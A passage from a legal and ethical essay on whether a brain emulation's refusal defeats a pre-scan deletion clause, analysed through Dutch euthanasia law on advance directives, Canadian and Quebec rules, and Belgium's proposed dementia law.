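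English law uses a similar test, which Pattinson describes in *Advance Refusals and the Personal Identity Objection*. A patient lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Pattinson adds that a person can have these abilities but be unable to use them. For example, a patient who is overcome with emotion whenever she thinks about her cancer cannot make decisions about it unless someone first helps her with the emotion. An operator might say the same of an emulation that panics whenever anyone mentions deletion, but the panic is a reasonable response to a threat the operator is making. At the very least, the operator would have to give the emulation time and help before concluding that it could not decide.

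A strange or unwise decision doesn't show incapacity either. Dent (2026), in *To Die, To Sleep No More*, cites an English case in which a man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia refused to have his leg amputated, although his doctors had advised it and he might die without it. The court found that he had the capacity to refuse. Capacity depends on whether the person can reason from premises to a conclusion, even one that others reject.

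Dent's article is half short story and half legal analysis. In the story, an AI finds the surviving consciousness of a dead man in deep space and has to establish whether he can consent to the use of his memories. In the analysis, Dent draws four elements of capacity from court decisions: comprehension, memory, ordered thinking and a sense of self. Dent notes that the law of consent grew up around the integrity of the body, but finds that a mind without a body could still have all four. This is speculation about future law, and no court has adopted it, but it suggests that existing definitions of capacity would not exclude an emulation just because it runs on a computer.

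### Why the refusal in situation A withdraws the clause

A faithful emulation of a competent person should pass the test. The clause resembles a valid Dutch directive only if the original could appraise their own interests when signing it. If the scan captured that ability and the model reproduces it, the emulation has it too. But if the original developed dementia between signing and scanning, a faithful emulation would inherit the dementia.

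If the emulation is found able to decide for itself, the operator is in the position of a physician whose patient wrote a directive years ago and now, with full understanding, refuses euthanasia. The physician cannot use the directive, and because the patient is not requesting euthanasia now, nothing meets the first due care criterion.

Someone might object that a faithful emulation would not refuse deletion. One respondent to the survey by McKenzie and colleagues remarked that a faithful emulation of a person enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. By the same reasoning, an emulation of someone who sincerely signed a deletion clause should still agree with it. If it refuses, the refusal may be a symptom of an error in the scan.

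An emulation's refusal to be deleted is not enough to show that it lacks the capacity to decide, even if the original's directive asked for deletion. A faithful copy starts with the original's attitudes, but it also has the original's ability to change its mind, and it has learned things the original could only imagine. The original might have expected life as an emulation to be intolerable, and the emulation may have found it tolerable. People who have not been emulated also revise their directives, as the patient in the 2016 case did. A refusal might be a reason to test the emulation's capacity more carefully, but if it also counted as proof of incapacity, only emulations that agreed to deletion could pass the test.

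Dent gives a more general reason to count the refusal. Consent is an exercise of autonomy, so a person who remains autonomous should be able to withdraw it. In the story, the dead man could not have withdrawn his consent in practice, because he would soon have forgotten giving it and nobody would have been there to hear him. The emulation in situation A has neither problem. Even an emulation that had forgotten signing could object once someone told it about the clause.

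The original might have foreseen this and added that nobody should listen to the emulation if it changes its mind. That would make the clause a self-binding directive, which needs a separate moral argument. Under the ordinary Dutch rule, that instruction has no effect while its author still has capacity.

### If the emulation is someone else

The discussion so far has treated the emulation as the person who signed the directive. An operator could reply that the original person died during the scan, and that the emulation is a new individual with no power to withdraw a document somebody else wrote.

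If the emulation is a different person from the original, the operator has a worse problem, because Dutch law lets nobody request another person's death, and having supplied the brain scan doesn't seem to justify an exception. To delete the emulation in situation A, the operator needs the original's signature to count as the emulation's consent, but also needs the emulation's refusal not to count as the original's, and no single answer about whether they are the same person is consistent with both.

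Philosophers know one half of this dilemma as the personal identity objection to advance directives. It draws on the view, associated with Derek Parfit, that a person continues to exist only as long as enough of their memories, character and other mental states continue. Severe dementia may break that continuity. As Pattinson explains, Rebecca Dresser concludes that the directive then has no moral authority, because it comes from someone else, and that carers should follow the present patient's best interests. Allen Buchanan agrees if the patient is still a person, roughly someone who is aware of existing over time, can appreciate reasons and can carry out a series of purposeful actions. In his view, imposing an earlier individual's decision on such a patient would be subjugation, comparable to slavery. If the patient is no longer a person, he thinks the decision should follow the earlier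 person's surviving interests.

The emulation in situation A is plainly a person by Buchanan's criteria, and the one in situation B probably is too. Pattinson discusses a woman with advanced dementia who reads her book in random order and paints the same picture every day. He expects that Buchanan would still count her as a person.

Emulation also reverses the usual dementia problem. A patient with dementia keeps the same body while her memories and character fade, whereas a good emulation has the memories and character but not the body. Theories that tie identity to psychology therefore tend to imply that the emulation is the original, or close enough to make no difference, while theories that tie identity to the living organism imply that it is somebody new. Of McKenzie and colleagues' 22 respondents, 16 at least leaned towards thinking that an optimal emulation would be a genuine revival,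 and five leaned the other way, though people who work in that field may be unusually hopeful about it. The survey report also cites a poll of philosophers on a similar puzzle, the teletransporter, in which about 40% called the process death and 35% called it survival.

Nobody has to settle the question to decide situation A. Pattinson shows why with an invented patient. Evan, a sedentary man and lifelong vegan, refuses in advance to have an animal valve put in his heart. A brain injury then appears to wipe out his memories permanently. Afterwards the patient identifies as a woman, Eve, who eats meat and exercises a lot. Eve needs a new valve and chooses an animal one because a mechanical one would limit her exercise. Her doctors consider her competent. If she is the same person as Evan, she has changed her mind, and if she is a different person, Evan had no authority over her. She gets the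 valve either way, and under English law no one would ask which description is correct.

The same reasoning applies to the emulation if we substitute continued existence for the valve. The cases differ in that Eve lives in Evan's body and her country's law already recognises her as a person, while no country's law yet recognises an emulation as one. But if a court did recognise the emulation as a person, it could reach Pattinson's conclusion without a theory of personal identity.

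Three arguments might still justify the clause. Under each, an earlier person's decision can have some force even if the later person is, in some sense, somebody else.

### Rights over one's former body

The most direct of these comes from Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*. Most writers who disagree with Dresser deny that dementia creates a new person, but Persad grants for the sake of argument that it does and still defends directives. He starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about a famous violinist who can survive only by being connected to another person's body. Thomson argued that the violinist's right to life does not include a right to use that body. Persad suggests that, in the same way, the person who existed before the dementia has rights over their former body that outlast them. Those rights might justify withdrawing artificial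 life support from the body, or at least limiting what its later occupant does with it.

An emulation does not occupy the original's body. Scanning destroyed the brain, and the emulation runs on hardware that belongs to the operator or somebody else. The nearest equivalent to the body is the scan data. A person could well have lasting rights over a detailed record of their own brain, perhaps strong enough to have an unused scan erased, as in situation C. But a running emulation does not burden the dead original in the way the violinist burdens the living person who has to lie connected to him.

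Thomson's argument also supports disconnecting the violinist, which is different from ensuring that nobody can ever revive him. For an emulation, it would support withdrawing computing power, and suspending the emulation would be enough to do that.

Persad sets limits that exclude situation A. He gives the earlier person's wishes great weight especially when they do not conflict with the later person's crucial interests, and continued existence is surely one of those. He also thinks that dementia usually does not create a new person, and he accepts that in those cases a patient with enough decision-making capacity may be able to overrule her own directive.

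### The clause as a contract

A pre-scan deletion clause would probably be part of a contract between the original and the company that runs the emulation. Contracts can bind people years later, and some take effect only after a party has died. Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, uses this feature of contracts to defend advance decisions. Dowie argues that a doctor offers care, the patient accepts it, and the doctor receives something in return, so their relationship has the elements of a contract, and an advance decision to refuse treatment is one of its terms. Like a life insurance policy, the decision takes effect when the patient's mental life has been interrupted, so the interruption is no reason to ignore it.

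Dowie argues that doctors must withhold treatment from patients who refused it in advance and have since lost capacity. This is narrower than a defence of deletion, because it does not require doctors to end a life. She considers the objection that a promise needs acceptance, which a future self without capacity cannot give, and answers that the patient negotiated the terms while still capable. But the emulation in situation A can accept or reject the terms, and it rejects them.

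She also concedes that a contract may not bind someone other than the person who made it. She replies that a patient keeps the same social and legal identity through dementia, largely because the body persists and other people go on treating the patient as the same individual. An emulation has lost the body, but it might keep the original's social and legal identity if the original's family and employer accept it under the original's name. It would then be the operator's customer, and an operator who deleted it would be insisting on a service that the customer had cancelled, although the customer might owe a cancellation fee.

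If the emulation is instead a third party, the contract resembles two people agreeing to the death of someone who took no part in the agreement. A life insurance policy can give a third party money and a will can give them a house, but neither can dispose of their life.

### Deleting one copy among several

Some supporters of emulation think deleting a copy need not kill anyone. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Kenneth Hayworth holds that personal identity consists mainly in memories, so making and deleting branches (copies with a shared past) could be permissible in some contexts as long as the memories persist. Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley hold instead that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, who dies when the branch is deleted.

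Hayworth's view is most plausible for a copy made a few minutes ago, because very little is lost if the operator deletes it and the other copy carries on. It is much less plausible for an emulation that has worked for ten years and formed its own friendships, because no other copy contains those ten years. Even if the view allowed that loss, it would not help an operator carrying out the example clause, which also requires erasing the scan and every other stored copy. On Hayworth's view, deletion is acceptable only if the memories persist somewhere, and here they would not.

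An operator could keep the scan and erase only the running emulation. That would not carry out the clause, and on Cerullo and Wiley's view it would still be a death. If a clause covered several copies, their view would also mean that each copy could decide only for itself, so the operator could not use one copy's acceptance to justify deleting another that refused.

### Incapacity that the operator causes

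An operator who cannot delete a capable emulation might try to make it incapable. McKenzie and colleagues mention the worry that a person's mind could run on a system whose controller does not act in their interests. Such a controller could damage the emulation's memory or language ability before testing its capacity. Less obviously, it could start a hundred copies with slightly different settings and present one that fails the test.

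The wording of the Dutch rule does not clearly rule out a physician causing a patient's incapacity and then relying on it. Buijsen reports that, according to the Supreme Court, the Act does not distinguish between causes of incapacity. But the cause in that case was dementia, and the Court did not have to consider incapacity caused by the physician.

There are still good reasons to exclude incapacity caused by damaging the emulation. If the emulation refused while it still had capacity, it has already withdrawn the clause, and later damage does not restore it. Similarly, a physician who sedated a patient in the middle of a refusal could not then rely on an old directive on the grounds that the patient could no longer express a will. The outcome depends on whether the refusal came before the damage, so applying this rule requires a record of which came first.

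An operator who wanted to avoid a refusal would therefore damage the emulation before anyone asked it about the clause. The nearest Dutch rule requires a patient to make the request without pressure or undue influence from others, which the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie call external voluntariness. If a relative keeps answering for the patient, for instance, the physician may need to speak to the patient alone. The rule concerns how a request comes about, so it would directly cover an operator who edited an emulation until it asked for deletion. It does not mention people who remove someone's ability to refuse. Extending it to them seems a small step, since destroying someone's ability to refuse influences them more completely than persuading them to agree.

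The purpose of the incapacity rule supports the same conclusion. A directive takes over when illness has deprived patients of a say they would otherwise have had. According to the ministers' letter, the Supreme Court also expects the due care criteria to compensate for the patient's inability to form and express a will. Someone who deliberately causes that inability creates the disadvantage the law tries to compensate for, and should not gain a power from it. Pattinson suspects that the personal identity objection owes much of its appeal to a different principle, that nobody's life-sustaining treatment should end at the whim of a third party. An operator who could activate a clause by degrading the emulation could delete it on a whim.

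Intent will often be hard to prove. An operator might compress an emulation to save memory, or install a faulty update, and find that it can no longer follow a conversation. It would be safer to disregard motive and bar any party that caused the incapacity from relying on the clause. The operator should also have to show what changes it made, because it holds the records and the emulation may not remember. In a similar safeguard in Dent's story, the AI that interviews the dead man sends its recording to Earth with a report from a second program, which checked whether the interviewer's strategy had helped produce his refusal.

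If a stored state from before the damage still exists, as it often will, the operator can also do what no physician can, which is to start it and ask what it would want. On Cerullo and Wiley's view, the restored emulation would be a separate person who could not decide for the damaged one, but its answer would still be much better evidence of what the damaged emulation would have wanted than the clause is.

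The hardest case is one in which someone else damaged the emulation. Suppose the original's clause said "if anyone tampers with my emulation, delete it", and a thief copies the emulation and cripples the copy. The original may have feared this, and a rescuer who finds the crippled copy has gained nothing from the damage. The copy's incapacity could then satisfy the first of the Dutch requirements, provided the rescuer cannot repair the copy or consult an earlier state. The rescuer would still have to establish what the original meant by tampering and what the copy's present behaviour shows.

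## When the emulation cannot decide: reading the clause and weighing the objection

The damaged emulation in situation B seems to have lost decision-making capacity, so its "not now" does not by itself withdraw the clause. Anyone relying on the clause would still have to find out whether its request for deletion covers the emulation's current state, and whether anything the emulation says or does counts against deleting it.

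### What a directive has to contain

In 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that a directive must contain a specific request for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia has left its author unable to express a will. A general statement that the author dreads dementia would not be enough. Buijsen reports that an author who wants euthanasia even without unbearable physical suffering must also make clear in the directive that they regard advanced dementia itself as unbearable.

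The Court linked the second requirement to the Act's history. Parliament mainly had in mind patients with dementia who also had a painful physical illness. A physician can often recognise that kind of pain in someone who no longer speaks. Without such an illness, the physician depends much more on what the patient wrote about the state they feared.

An emulation's clause would almost always need an extra statement showing that the original considered the emulation's mental condition unbearable. An emulation has no tumour or broken hip, and if it has a simulated body that hurts, the operator could presumably turn the pain off. The case for deletion would therefore rest on its mental condition.

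As worded, the example clause meets neither requirement. "Can no longer recognise my children" describes an impairment that an emulation could have while still being able to decide about deletion. The clause also gives no reason for deletion. The original may have thought such an existence unbearable, or may have wanted to spare the children the sight of it, and only the first motive would satisfy the Dutch rule.

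### Reading the clause in context

When a directive is not entirely clear, circumstances beyond its wording can also show what its author intended, as in the 2016 case. *Jaarverslag 2020* (2021), the annual report of the Dutch regional review committees (RTE), lists how to read such a directive as the first of three pressing questions that the Supreme Court had answered.

For an emulation, the other circumstances might include the original's letters, recordings of the meetings before the scan, and the children's memories. These could settle what "recognise" means. Suppose the emulation cannot name its daughter in a photograph but knows her voice on the telephone. If the original had watched a parent forget the whole family and had often spoken about it, the clause probably refers to that kind of loss, which has not happened here.

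It is less clear whether context can supply something the clause leaves out. The committees say a directive must at least request euthanasia for when the patient has lost capacity. Yet the Supreme Court accepted the 2016 directive, whose wording seemed to require the patient's own judgement, so the line between interpreting a text and adding to it is not sharp. An operator could reasonably argue that someone who wrote about not recognising their children was thinking of severe dementia. That argument would be strong if the original had told several people so, but weak if the only evidence was a sentence in a scanning company's standard form.

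The Dutch committees also give more weight to a directive that the patient has since updated or confirmed aloud. The original cannot do this after a fatal scan, but a healthy emulation could. Its confirmation would carry more weight than the original's signature because it would be the emulation's own directive about its own future. It would then hardly matter whether the two are the same person. An emulation damaged from the start would never have the chance to update or confirm the directive.

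### What an objection can still do after capacity is lost

A contraindication is something a patient says or does that counts against carrying out the directive. Under the committees' policy at the time of the 2016 case, as Buijsen describes it, contraindications were clear signs that the patient did not want to die, and the physician had to be sure there were none. After the Supreme Court's ruling the committees changed this. They published the new text in November 2020 as an insert to their Euthanasia Code, RTE's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*. A physician following it would reason roughly like this:

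1. Establish when the patient made the statement or showed the behaviour. If the patient could still express a will about euthanasia at that time, it may count as withdrawing or changing the directive, and then euthanasia cannot take place.
2. If the patient had already lost that ability, the statement can no longer withdraw or change anything. Treat it as information about the patient's physical and mental condition, together with the illness and the rest of the patient's behaviour.
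3. Compare that condition with the situation in the directive. If the foreseen situation has not arisen, the request cannot be granted.
4. Ask whether the statement or behaviour casts doubt on the patient's suffering. A physician who is not convinced that the patient is suffering unbearably cannot go ahead.

A woman's directive might ask for euthanasia when she no longer knows her husband. If she says "I don't want to die" after losing capacity, this does not cancel the directive. But if her face lights up whenever he walks in, she may well still know him, in which case the situation she described has not arrived. A man who wrote his directive expecting to be miserable in a nursing home might instead eat well and sing along with the radio. This does not revoke his directive either, but a physician would struggle to call his suffering unbearable.

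Dutch newspapers reported mainly on revocation. According to NRC's *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020), a directive would now remain valid even if the patient was deeply demented and no longer knew what they were saying. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) described the new guidance as a relaxation. Both were right, but a doctor may still be unable to act on a valid directive, because the patient's behaviour can show that one of the other conditions is not met.

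Den Hartogh (2024), in *Het behandelverbod uitgehold*, states the principle behind the second step, which is that people cannot undo while incompetent a legal effect they brought about while competent. Den Hartogh connects this with article 3:34 of the Dutch Civil Code and the general rule that people can change their legal position only if they can reasonably appraise the interests involved. Someone with advanced dementia cannot rewrite a will, and on this view cannot revoke a euthanasia request either. Den Hartogh accepts that an incapacitated patient's wish to live can still be a contraindication, for instance because it raises doubt about whether the patient is suffering unbearably.

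Other accounts of the ruling give the patient a little more say. In Buijsen's version, later statements can no longer "automatically" count as a withdrawal, which suggests that they sometimes might. The committees' insert has no such qualification. An opinion piece defending the judgment, NRC's *Euthanasie is juist niet het doden van een weerloze patiënt* (2020), describes contraindications as signs that the patient no longer supports the directive, and says the physician should weigh them against the request. This fits badly with den Hartogh's principle that a person who has lost capacity can no longer withdraw their support for the directive. The Supreme Court's own summary is closer to den Hartogh's reading, since its example is words or behaviour showing that the patient's condition is not the one anticipated in the directive.

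### How the rule has worked since 2020

The committees soon had cases to apply the ruling to. RTE's *Judgment 2020-118* (2020), published on 19 November, found that a general practitioner had acted carefully in ending the life of a patient with advanced dementia on the basis of a directive. Such cases require "great caution", according to the summary. The committees routinely invite the physician to explain the decision in person when the patient had lost capacity because of dementia.

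Den Hartogh counted two cases in the annual reports for 2020, six each for 2021 and 2022, and nine for 2023. The figures do not show how many physicians considered a directive and then stopped because of what the patient said or did.

The committees revised the Code again in 2022. Den Hartogh thinks this edition leaves less room for euthanasia in advanced dementia than the Supreme Court intended, and makes the same complaint about *Beslissingen rond het levenseinde*, the 2021 position of the Royal Dutch Medical Association (KNMG). The profession was already stricter than the law before the ruling, so many physicians would probably stop well short of what the Court allows.

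### Applying the steps to "not now"

The date of the objection matters in situation B too. If the emulation was damaged from the start, it has never made a competent statement, so only the original could have withdrawn the clause. A remark to a daughter a month before the scan ("I'm no longer sure about that deletion business") might be enough to withdraw it. If the damage came later, the healthy emulation may have said something about the clause. Its operator may well have a complete log, which somebody would have to search before relying on the clause.

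If there was no earlier withdrawal, "not now" counts as evidence about the emulation's present condition, but the evidence is weak. The phrase could express a wish to go on existing or a dislike of the conversation, or it could be a habit the emulation falls back on when it cannot follow a question.

An operator could investigate what an objection means in a way that a physician cannot, by starting the emulation several times from the same stored state and asking a different question each time. If the emulation says "not now" both to being deleted and to being kept running, its words show no preference between the two. If it refuses deletion however the question is worded and welcomes another day, it has a fairly stable preference, even though it cannot make a decision. But a conscious emulation would really experience each run, and a hundred interviews about its own deletion could be cruel.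 A few short conversations about other subjects would be a better start.

Even a stable preference for living does not rule out unbearable suffering, since people in great distress often want to live. But the Dutch rule requires the physician to be convinced of the suffering, so the patient does not have to prove contentment. If an operator has no evidence of distress comparable to what the geriatrician recorded in 2016, the clause fails at the fourth step, and "not now" is one more reason to doubt that the emulation is suffering.

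The inquiry can also end at the third step. Someone who signs a clause about no longer recognising their children probably imagines a progressive, incurable illness. They may not have imagined a faulty software update, or an emulation that never had the memories and does not miss them. The clause's wording would cover both cases, but an interpreter looking for the original's intention might conclude that the original foresaw neither.

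### The human rights that the Court did not discuss

Buijsen's complaint that the Supreme Court ignored fundamental rights is directly relevant to how much an incapacitated patient's objection should count. Dutch courts may not review an Act of Parliament against the Constitution, but they must set aside national law that conflicts with directly applicable treaty provisions, such as articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court could therefore have tested the Euthanasia Act against those articles.

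In a Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights limited the article 8 right to people who can freely reach a decision about their death and act on it. States have wide discretion in balancing that right against their duty to protect life under article 2, and no state has to allow euthanasia.

Buijsen derives two limits from this case law for a country that allows euthanasia. Its rules must adequately protect the lives of vulnerable people, and they must not be so strict that people cannot exercise the right to choose their death in practice. A rule that ignored everything an incapacitated patient said would come close to the first limit, while one that made every directive depend on the patient's later agreement would come close to the second. The Dutch rule on contraindications lies somewhere between them.

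The 2016 patient had interests under both articles, so a court basing its judgment on the Convention would have had to explain why her earlier choice prevailed over her later statements that she did not want to die.

This analysis would probably be less favourable to deleting an emulation than to euthanasia in the Dutch cases. If a court accepted that the emulation has a right to life, the state would owe its protection to the emulation, because the emulation is the one who would die. The article 8 argument is also weaker than in a dementia case, because article 8 protects a choice about one's own death, and it is disputed whether the original and the emulation are the same person.

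The United Nations disability convention could support the emulation's objection even more strongly. Den Hartogh discusses a Dutch guideline on decision-making in long-term care, published by the foundation SKILZ in December 2023. According to the guideline, a directive can never fully replace a client's current wishes, even if the client has lost capacity. The working group relied on article 12 of the convention. The convention's monitoring committee interprets that article to mean that impaired decision-making ability is never a reason to override a person's present will. On that interpretation, the "not now" in situation B would carry much the same weight as the informed refusal in situation A.

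Den Hartogh rejects this as a statement of Dutch law, because the Netherlands ratified the convention with a reservation against this interpretation. Den Hartogh also argues that if a lack of capacity never justified setting someone's wishes aside, there would be no point in assessing capacity, yet the rest of the guideline explains how to assess it. Both objections seem right for the Netherlands, although a country that made no reservation could not use the first.

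### Reading article 2(2) more narrowly

In *Dementia & Euthanasia*, Vink defends the literal reading of article 2(2), under which a physician cannot use a directive while the patient can still express a will. Vink thinks people with advanced dementia can express a will. It may be hard for others to understand and may differ from what they wanted ten years earlier, but Vink sees no basis for recognising it only when it agrees with the old one.

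Vink finds some support in the review committee's remark that the 2016 patient might still have had a will about the needle. The committee's point is narrower than Vink's, since a wish not to be pricked is not a wish about dying. The physician had treated the patient's statements as mere emotions. Vink replies that the Act does not require expressions of will "on a cognitive level".

Under Vink's narrow reading, article 2(2) would still have a small but real use, despite the objection that it would have almost none. It would cover awake patients who cannot express a will. Den Hartogh recalls that the first reported euthanasia based on the article, in 2009, involved a patient with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The committees' insert also lists lowered consciousness and palliative sedation as possible causes of this inability. The better argument against Vink is that parliament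 meant to include dementia. Den Hartogh calls that intention indisputable, and Vink concedes that the debates in both chambers support the usual reading.

Vink also has a moral objection, which applies differently to emulations. People write these directives because they are determined never to reach a certain state, but they have already reached it by the time anyone uses the directive. They could have asked for euthanasia in person in the early stages of dementia, and Vink, who has counselled people planning their own deaths for more than twenty years, thinks anyone with so strong a conviction should have acted then. Instead, a physician has to end the life of a patient who hardly knows what is happening and who bears the consequences of the earlier delay.

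This criticism has some force against a healthy emulation that notices its memory failing and does nothing about the clause. It doesn't apply to an emulation damaged from the start, because neither the emulation nor the original lived through an early stage in which one of them could have asked for death. The original could have avoided the risk only by refusing the scan, which makes the original's reliance on a written clause easier to excuse. But the damaged emulation would still bear the consequences of a decision it took no part in.

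### Would a duty to ask make directives useless?

The District Court and the review committees rejected a duty to reconfirm because it would defeat the purpose of a directive, which people write for a time when they can no longer answer.

The argument works well against requiring the patient to say yes. That requirement would exclude every patient who is silent or confused. It would also be odd to count a patient's agreement when their objection supposedly means nothing.

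This argument is weaker against a rule that only lets a refusal stop the procedure. A directive would still be usable for calm or silent patients, because they would not have to confirm anything, and would fail only for patients who object. How much the rule would weaken directives depends on how many incapacitated patients object, which the Dutch case numbers do not show.

The difference in consequences can justify a rule that treats the same confused words as too unreliable to authorise a death but reliable enough to prevent one, even if this seems inconsistent. If a physician wrongly takes a confused "no" seriously, the patient goes on living and the physician can reassess next week, whereas nobody can correct the mistake of ignoring a meaningful "no".

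With emulations, this reasoning supports caution at first, because deletion is as final as death. But it has a weakness that is hard to see in the dementia cases, where a patient whom a physician wrongly spares will still die within some years. A damaged emulation has no natural lifespan, so if it is suffering and keeps saying "not now", a rule that always obeys those words could keep it running for centuries. A rule that lets refusal stop deletion would therefore need regular reviews and some way to relieve the emulation's suffering in the meantime.

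### Canada and Quebec

Section 241.2 of Canada's Criminal Code contains a rule of this kind. Patients must normally consent again immediately before they receive the drug that will end their life, but since March 2021 a person whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable can waive that final consent. To do so, they must already have met all the other conditions for assisted dying. They must also agree in writing with a physician or nurse practitioner to receive the drug on a specified day, and consent to receiving it on or before that day if they lose capacity.

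The waiver works only if the person does not later show refusal or resistance "by words, sounds or gestures". Involuntary responses to physical contact do not count. Once a person has refused or resisted, the practitioner can never again rely on the advance consent. The Code does not require that the person understood what they were refusing.

The exception for involuntary responses would not help an operator delete an emulation, since deletion involves no physical contact. A refusal would also permanently end the consent, and with it the practitioner's authority, even if the emulation said "not now" and meant only to put off the decision.

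The waiver covers a short period before a planned death. Quebec went further on 30 October 2024, when it began to accept advance requests from people with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity. With professional help, the patient describes the signs of illness that should lead to assisted dying. A physician or specialised nurse practitioner must later find that the patient shows those signs and have reason to believe that the suffering is unbearable. The clinician must respect any refusal the patient shows. The federal Criminal Code did not provide for such requests when Quebec began accepting them, so the province's chief prosecutor told prosecutors not to bring charges over deaths that complied with the Quebec rules.

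A person who signs a deletion clause before a scan may be healthy. Quebec would not accept an advance request for euthanasia from a healthy person, because it requires people to know which illness they have and how it is likely to progress. Nobody today could give the person being scanned a comparable forecast of life as an emulation, because no human has ever been emulated.

### The Belgian proposal

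Belgian law is currently stricter than Dutch law because an advance declaration there covers only irreversible coma. A person with dementia must therefore ask for euthanasia while still capable. According to VUB, a university in Brussels, the original bill would have covered every kind of acquired incapacity, including dementia, but its sponsors narrowed it to win over members of the former Christian People's Party.

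Lode Deconinck, who had young-onset dementia and was known from a television programme, had euthanasia in February 2026 at the age of 54. De Standaard's *Brede steun voor ruimere euthanasiewet, maar twijfel groeit over aanpak Verlinden* (2026) quotes him as calling his situation a heart-rending choice between saying goodbye too early and wasting away for years. An open letter asking for a wider law received almost 40,000 signatures within a month.

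The government had already agreed to work towards one, and Belgium's advisory committee on bioethics had recommended it. According to De Standaard's *Ook met gevorderde dementie moet euthanasie mogelijk zijn* (2025), the committee wanted to include people who are still conscious but whose capacity and ability to express their will have suffered irreparable damage. That description doesn't require a dementia diagnosis, so it would fit situation B better than most existing laws do. But the word "irreparable" would exclude the emulation if the operator still had a healthy earlier state to repair it from.

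Justice minister Annelies Verlinden, a Flemish Christian Democrat (CD&V), wrote a first draft in the summer of 2026 and sent it to health minister Frank Vandenbroucke of the socialist party Vooruit. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases*, published on 1 October, gives the example of a person writing that they would want euthanasia once they no longer recognised their own children. That condition is almost identical to the first trigger in the example clause.

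As well as writing the declaration, the patient would have to make a care plan with doctors, relatives or another trusted person, and consider palliative care. If the patient later said no or showed signs of resisting, doctors would not act on the declaration, even if the patient had reached the stage it described and the family believed the patient had wanted euthanasia. Doctors and other specialists would discuss the case again. As reported, the proposal does not settle whether they could then still decide in favour of euthanasia.

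The coalition parties disagree about this. The European Institute of Bioethics, which opposes the extension, reports in *Euthanasia in cases of advanced dementia* (2026) that CD&V made respect for current wishes one of its principles in April. De Morgen's *'Wij aanvaarden de krijtlijnen van cd&v niet'* (2026) reports that Vooruit rejected CD&V's outline in May and accused the party of playing for time. Vooruit wants people who write a declaration to be confident that others will follow it. CD&V's president, Sammy Mahdi, replied in the autumn that no doctor would want to perform euthanasia on someone who seemed to be refusing. The geriatrician Nele Van Den Noortgate cited surveys in which 80% of doctors said they would not want to.

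Those surveys are good evidence of what doctors would be willing to do, which matters because a right to euthanasia is of little use to a patient if no doctor will perform it. They are weaker evidence of what the law should permit. They also have little bearing on emulations, since an operator could delete one with a command, without physically restraining anyone or seeing their face.

### Situation B under three sets of rules

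The table applies each set of rules to the damaged emulation, assuming that a court treats it as a patient.

| Question | Netherlands | Canada's waiver of final consent | Belgian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the clause serve as a request? | Possibly, if other evidence shows that the original meant a state of incapacity and thought it unbearable. | No. It names no day, and no practitioner has approved the original for assisted dying. | Not by itself. The original would also have needed a care plan. |
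| What effect does "not now" have? | It is evidence about the emulation's condition and does not revoke the clause. | It stops the deletion, whether or not the emulation understands the subject. | It stops the deletion at least for the time being. |
| What happens next? | Deletion remains possible only if the foreseen situation has arisen and the emulation is suffering unbearably. | Nobody can use the advance consent again. | Doctors and other specialists reconsider the case. |

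Of the three, the Belgian proposal takes "not now" most literally, as a request to wait. The Dutch rule gives the words less authority but requires more investigation into what they reveal.

The Canadian rule is the simplest to apply, but an operator could manipulate it in either direction. An operator that profits from the emulation's work could keep it working indefinitely by training it to say "not now" whenever anybody mentions the clause. One that wanted to be rid of the emulation could delete it while it was suspended and unable to object. A right to stop the procedure by objecting protects an emulation only if somebody wakes it, tells it what is about to happen and gives it time to answer.

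## Whether the emulation is suffering and whether anything short of deletion would help

Even if the clause covers the damaged emulation's condition, and nothing the emulation has said or done since counts decisively against deletion, a Dutch physician in the same position could not proceed on that basis alone. A directive replaces only the patient's request. The physician must also be convinced that the patient is suffering unbearably now, with no prospect of improvement, and that there is no reasonable alternative to euthanasia.

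### What the physician has to establish

The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Euthanasia Code 2022* (2022), an earlier edition of the committees' guidance, explains these terms. Suffering is unbearable if the particular patient cannot bear it, given their life history, character, values and stamina. It has no prospect of improvement if the illness is incurable and nothing can relieve the symptoms enough. An alternative is reasonable if it substantially relieves the suffering within a reasonable time and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The alternative need not be a medical treatment, and the patient has a large say in whether it is reasonable.

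The patient must be suffering when the physician acts. According to the ministers' 2020 letter to the Tweede Kamer, a written description of when the author expects to suffer is not sufficient by itself. This rules out a reading that the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' English summary, an unofficial translation, might suggest. The summary describes a patient "facing a future of unbearable suffering", which could be taken to mean that expected suffering is enough.

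In early dementia, fear of decline can be a large part of what makes life unbearable. A patient who no longer understands the illness cannot fear its course in the same way, so the physician has to find the suffering in the patient's present life. Similarly, the original may have dreaded no longer recognising their children, but the damaged emulation may not know that it has children.

### How physicians infer suffering from behaviour

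A patient with advanced dementia and no painful physical illness can still meet the requirement if their lasting behaviour shows unbearable suffering. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees reviewed such a case in judgment 2019-79. A man in his eighties with Alzheimer's disease had asked in his directive for euthanasia if, among other things, he no longer recognised close family and friends. He had lost capacity before the physician who acted on the directive became involved.

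That physician saw the man ten times. On one visit to the nursing home, the physician could not tell whether he was suffering. On an evening visit, the man was very agitated, and he became angry and sad when his wife said goodbye. According to the care records, this happened regularly. He walked around aimlessly all day, often stopping in front of walls. He slept little and took out his anger on other residents. The committee accepted the physician's conclusion because the physician had observed him long and carefully, and because his condition kept getting worse despite the staff's efforts.

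A patient can have cheerful moments and still suffer unbearably. The 2016 patient laughed off a question about dying, and one physician found her cheerful. But according to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees (RTE), an independent physician described her life as a succession of incidents involving "aggression, despair, restlessness and exhaustion". The committee accepted that her suffering was unbearable. The woman in RTE judgment 2020-118 also had good moments after she first discussed euthanasia with her doctor, but these had largely gone by the end. She no longer recognised her children, and being with them without her husband made her restless.

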